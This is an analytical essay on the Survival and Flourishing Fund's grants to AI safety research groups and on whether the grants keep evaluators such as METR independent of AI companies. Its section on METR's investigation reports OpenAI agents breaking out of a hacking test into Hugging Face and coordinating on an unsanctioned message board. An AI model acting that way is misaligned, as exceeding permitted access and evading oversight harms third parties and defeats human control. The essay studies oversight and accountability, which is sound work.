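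FAR AI fits the argument best. SFF recommended $524,000 in the second half of 2022, around the time FAR AI became an independent charity. In Grantable's records, direct grants from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, begin in 2023. Good Ventures could have given earlier through an intermediary, so even here SFF may not have been first. SFF's recommendations in 2023 exceeded FAR AI's total spending that year, so its support was certainly important by then. Coefficient's $28.7 million came more than two years later, when FAR AI had a team and published work. It is impossible to say whether FAR AI would have got that far without SFF, since another donor might have stepped in.

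SFF's speculation grants usually arrive within a month. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* once described about 20 people with a combined budget of roughly $10 million for making these grants. But Resolution went from its first conversation with Coefficient to a confirmed $160 million in six weeks, so SFF no longer has much of a speed advantage over a large funder that wants to support a group. SFF may still be faster for people Coefficient hasn't noticed, because Coefficient usually finds grantees through its own research, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, whereas anyone can apply for a speculation grant.

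SFF's general support also comes with few restrictions, so a group can spend it on rent, salaries or a project that no donor has asked for. At the end of 2024, donors had restricted about two thirds of FAR AI's $22.5 million in net assets to particular purposes or periods. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* describes one such grant for events and outreach and another for office space. However, Open Philanthropy's big grants to Redwood and ARC were also for general support, so SFF's advantage depends on the recipient.

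A final argument for SFF is that a field with one dominant donor needs another funder who can disagree with it. The S-Process suits this role because a grant needs only one enthusiastic Recommender. METR's 2026 recommendation, which Tallinn alone funded, is a possible example. The argument is weaker now that Moskovitz supplies over half of SFF's funding for technical research. His SFF grants still go through different judges from Coefficient's, which helps if the judges disagree, but the benefit is smaller because a Funder in the S-Process can decline to fund a group he dislikes.

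### The case that SFF is now marginal

SFF grants probably make little difference to groups with large multi-year grants. FAR AI can expect an average of $9.6 million a year from Coefficient until 2028, and SFF's unconditional $200,000 in 2025 was about 2% of that. In 2024, FAR AI earned $610,000 in investment income, compared with $383,000 from SFF, and its year-end net assets would have covered more than two and a half years of spending at that year's rate. Unrestricted money is worth more to FAR AI than restricted money, but it already had $7.7 million in unrestricted funds.

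Redwood shows that a group can manage without SFF. It has not appeared on SFF's list since early 2023, yet Stan reported that it was one of two outside organizations OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SFF's early grants may have helped Redwood reach that position, but that is no reason to think another $1 million from SFF would make much difference to it now.

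The large grants could also reduce how much SFF's money buys. Resolution says it will pay well above nonprofit and academic norms, and it is hiring from the same small pool of researchers as groups that rely on SFF grants. Those groups may have to raise salaries or lose staff. However, Resolution plans to give a small part of its base grant to outside alignment research and shared services, which would reduce the effect on some of them.

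This case is much weaker for small organizations. A new group can quickly need more than the Transformative AI Fund usually gives, since the fund expects grants above $300,000 to be rare, while still being too small or unusual to attract millions from Coefficient. SFF's typical technical grants, such as those to Simplex and Timaeus in 2026, fall between those amounts.

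## Whether the grants keep research groups independent of AI companies

A research group can depend on an AI company in four ways. The company may pay the group, control its access to unreleased models, internal records and employees, or give it computing credits to run the company's models for free. The group's staff may also have worked for the company, hope to work there, or have close friends who do. A group is independent to the extent that the company cannot use any of these to influence what the group studies or publishes.

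A group can be independent of AI companies but still depend on a single donor. Resolution, for example, is funded only by Coefficient Giving and would be in serious trouble if Coefficient left. Conversely, a group with contracts from five AI companies could survive the loss of any one of them, but all five might dislike the same finding.

The argument that SFF's grants protect groups from AI companies has three premises:

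1. A group that an AI company pays is less free to publish findings against it.
2. SFF's money is not AI company money.
3. SFF's money is large and steady enough to replace what a company would pay.

Even if all three were true, they would cover only money.

### Taking money from AI companies

A group that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its report. Payment doesn't always have this effect. Accountants charge the firms they audit, but they must follow legal rules about conflicts of interest, while AI evaluators largely set their own rules.

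METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by their employees or at their direction. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, described an earlier, looser policy of accepting gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. SFF would count a gift from an AI company employee toward METR's $1,426,000 matching pledge for 2026, but METR cannot accept one and has to find the money elsewhere.

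The policy has one large exception. METR uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies for its evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, and companies charge by the token. Barnes acknowledged that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives."

FAR AI and Apollo Research have both received AI company money indirectly, through the AI Safety Fund. Pooled money threatens a group's independence less than a contract with one company does, because no single company is the funder. Apollo's project on detecting scheming is also unlikely to embarrass one backer more than the others. But the fund became less independent of the companies when their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, took over its management.

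SFF's grants matter more to Apollo than to FAR AI. A grant of about $450,000, the average in that cohort, would be less than 2% of FAR AI's 2024 revenue but more than the $315,000 that SFF recommended for Apollo in 2026. Apollo also has investors to satisfy and sells, or plans to sell, tools for monitoring AI coding agents, whose makers could become its customers or competitors. SFF's grant doesn't cover the product business, so it does little to reduce this commercial pressure.

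### Donors with shares in AI companies

SFF's two main donors have both invested in AI companies. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and he led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Moskovitz also invested in that round. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, alleges that Moskovitz put his Anthropic stock into his foundation, Good Ventures, where it makes up most of the portfolio. Bass says the stock was worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Those figures come from a social media post and may be unreliable.

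Bass's conclusion that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" is greatly exaggerated. METR's list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient, and none of Moskovitz's money in SFF's 2026 round went to METR. Some of his money may reach METR through pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, which METR lists as a supporter. The link to Moskovitz's money is much stronger for FAR AI and Redwood Research, which have received tens of millions of dollars from Coefficient.

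Anthropic cannot cancel an SFF grant after an unfavorable report, but a donor who owns Anthropic shares could decline to renew one and would have a financial motive to do so. By Bass's figure, a report that took 1% off Anthropic's share price would cost Good Ventures $77 million, about 14 times what Moskovitz gave technical groups through SFF in 2026. If the foundation owns the stock, the loss would reduce its future grants, not Moskovitz's personal wealth. That is only partly reassuring, because groups hoping for those grants would then have their own reason to want Anthropic to do well.

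The donors show little sign of avoiding critics of AI companies. In 2025, when Tallinn was the only Funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which rates AI companies' safety practices, and $251,000 for OAISIS, which supports insiders who want to raise concerns. An investor trying to protect his shares would be unlikely to fund either. But these grants are evidence only of Tallinn's choices so far, and no rule requires him or Moskovitz to fund such groups in the future.

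The donors' investments may be a bigger risk to the amount of grant money than to what it funds. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men are "pretty leveraged into AI," meaning that much of their wealth would disappear if AI companies lost most of their value. Chen asked how likely an 80% fall was within two years. One commenter on the draft quoted a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's model, but would have guessed higher. In such a crash, SFF, Coefficient and donors who work at AI companies would all have less to give at once, so having several funders would protect a group less than it seems to. Another commenter thought this might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled.

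Stan made a similar point about the whole field, calling independent scrutiny of leading AI models "a derivative of frontier AI valuations." Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since gone public. If Berger is right, more of the funding for scrutiny of AI companies will come from people who got rich from those companies.

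### Who can influence a grant

Recommenders judge SFF's applicants, so a donor's investments may matter less than they would at an ordinary foundation. A Funder who wanted to deny a particular group money would have to overrule people who had studied it, but the Funder has the power to do so. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and helped build the S-Process, explained in a conversation with Chen that the Funder decides last and sees which grants would result before committing money. A Funder who had planned to give $2 million can cut it to $200,000 or pull out. Habryka considers this a strength because the Funder can check whether Recommenders are gaming the system.

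Recommenders can have ties to the industry too. Irene Solaiman, one of three Recommenders on the 2025 Fairness Track, is policy chief at Hugging Face. The company does not develop leading models, and that track supplied only $15,000 of METR's $548,000, so nothing suggests a problem. But three of the twelve Recommenders that year were anonymous, so outsiders cannot rule out that one of them worked for an AI company.

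SFF's managers also have influence. Habryka told Chen that SFF had become "risk averse and opinionated" about which grants it allows. He gave two examples:

- SFF had blocked speculation grants to all advocacy organizations, including about 25 that had expected the money. He guessed that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million.
- SFF had adopted a permanent ban on applicants who do anything resembling advocacy of violence, even telling jokes in which a fictional character advocates it. Habryka thought this would discourage legitimate speech.

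Habryka was planning a competing platform at the time, which gave him a reason to find fault. But SFF recommended $1,311,000 for his organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, in 2025, so he also had something to lose. The block on advocacy grants should matter little to groups like Timaeus that do only research. It is more worrying for a group like Palisade, which aims its experiments at policymakers and might reasonably wonder whether they count as advocacy. Such a group could be independent of AI companies and still have to consider its funder's views.

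### Whether the money is large and steady enough

To stay independent, a group needs to know that it can lose a company's support and still pay its staff next year. SFF is poorly suited to giving that assurance because it usually decides grants one year at a time, and the amount it recommended for METR fell by 94% between early 2023 and 2024. In 2026, about 65% of the amount it recommended for METR was a pledge. The remaining $775,000 was outright funding, equal to roughly 9% of METR's 2024 spending.

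The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says one aim of the pledges is to increase recipients' "fundraising robustness and independence." The pledges probably make groups less dependent on SFF, since a group has to find other donors in order to collect. It is less clear whether they make groups less dependent on AI companies, since those companies and their employees are among the richest possible donors and their gifts count too. For a group without METR's restrictions, asking them might be the easiest way to collect.

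METR takes the better approach of refusing certain donors and recruiting many others. It says on its fundraising page that it stays independent by relying on "a wide range of independent donors." They include the Audacious Project, several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. SFF is useful as one of these sources but could not replace the others.

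Other technical groups have less varied funding. A group with grants from both SFF and Coefficient may be relying on Moskovitz for both. Moskovitz's money made up 88% of FAR AI's 2026 SFF recommendation, and FAR AI also had a Coefficient grant more than thirty times as large.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to analyze the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, while Greenblatt works for Redwood and was contracting with METR.

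METR took no payment from OpenAI, so its donors, including SFF, covered its costs. But it used about $400,000 worth of free credits in six days on OpenAI's premises, equal to about half the outright funding SFF recommended for METR in 2026. METR could have paid $400,000 from its budget for one investigation, but it would struggle to pay full price for all the credits it uses.

OpenAI supplied most of what the investigators needed besides salaries:

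| What the investigation needed | Who controlled it | Could a grant replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' pay | METR | Yes |
| About $400,000 in credits | OpenAI | Yes, at a high cost |
| Higher limits on use, and a model without its usual cybersecurity safeguards | OpenAI | No |
| Agents' transcripts and messages | OpenAI | No |
| Interviews with OpenAI researchers | OpenAI | No |
| Choice of questions and dates | OpenAI, by agreement with METR | No |
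| Permission to publish non-public information | OpenAI | No |

OpenAI was fairly generous with some of the access it gave the investigators. The original plan was for two days on site and about 285 transcripts. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided another 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It also raised their usage limit tenfold.

The agreement limited the scope of the investigation to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added, and to events from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could not examine whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were effective. They also could not run the internal model that produced about 90% of the transcripts in the larger set. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to that model either.

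OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. It allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had more than 100. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

A footnote by Wijk and colleagues is the best evidence of how research groups depend on AI companies for access. They wrote that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. So METR felt some of the pressure a paid contractor would feel, even though it was not paid. A larger grant would not have removed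 this pressure, because METR stood to lose access.

The report was still damaging to OpenAI. It described about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicating on an unsanctioned message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI probably wouldn't have published that if it had full control. In comments on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader praised the authors but argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, since METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for free tokens and access next time. Another reader thought the report was limited but better than having only OpenAI's account. Both were right, since METR's funding let it do the work without charging a fee, but OpenAI still decided how much METR could see.

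Anthropic's newer arrangement gives METR more access but leaves a similar weakness. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team, which will publish its risk assessments. It also said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

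### Ties between people

Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research center, Constellation, which hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR might have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some critics have also attacked evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many supporters in AI safety.

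*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, a set of independence rules from the AI Evaluator Forum. The AEF-1 checklist asks whether evaluators currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but not about recent jobs or pending offers. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. When METR assessed Anthropic before the company's stock market listing, one of the evaluators was discussing a job there, but METR could still truthfully answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and later contributed to a METR report that evaluated OpenAI.

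Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. The Hugging Face investigation illustrates how such stakes could bias an evaluator against a company as well as in its favor. Redwood's main known funder is Coefficient, and if Bass is right about Good Ventures, some of the wealth behind Coefficient is in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, so any bias would have been against OpenAI. The report shows no sign of bias, but readers should have this information.

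Grants can slightly weaken staff ties to AI companies by funding better salaries, which would make a job offer from a company less tempting. Barnes wrote that fundraising limits METR's recruiting, especially given how much AI companies pay. A rule requiring evaluators to disclose job offers from AI companies or withdraw from the assessment would probably do more, and would cost almost nothing.

Evaluators also depend on a company's employees for information, and donors can't make those employees talk. Wijk and colleagues spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and described many of them as forthcoming. An employee who feared losing their job over such a conversation would say less, and METR might never learn what they had withheld.

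### Research that needs no permission

Grants can protect the independence of some kinds of research much better than others. Groups like Timaeus and Simplex can do much of their work on small models that they train themselves or on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They need salaries and computing power, which grants can pay for. AI companies also offer help with this work. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. But SFF's 2026 recommendation for Simplex was about 13 times that amount, so Simplex could easily turn down such an offer.

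METR needs a company's cooperation to study an unreleased model or an incident inside the company. SFF can pay METR's investigators, and a wide range of donors can let it refuse bad terms, but if it does, nobody outside the company sees the evidence. No grant can solve that problem, but laws suggested by one LessWrong commenter would. They would force companies to admit investigators after sufficiently serious incidents, with the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.
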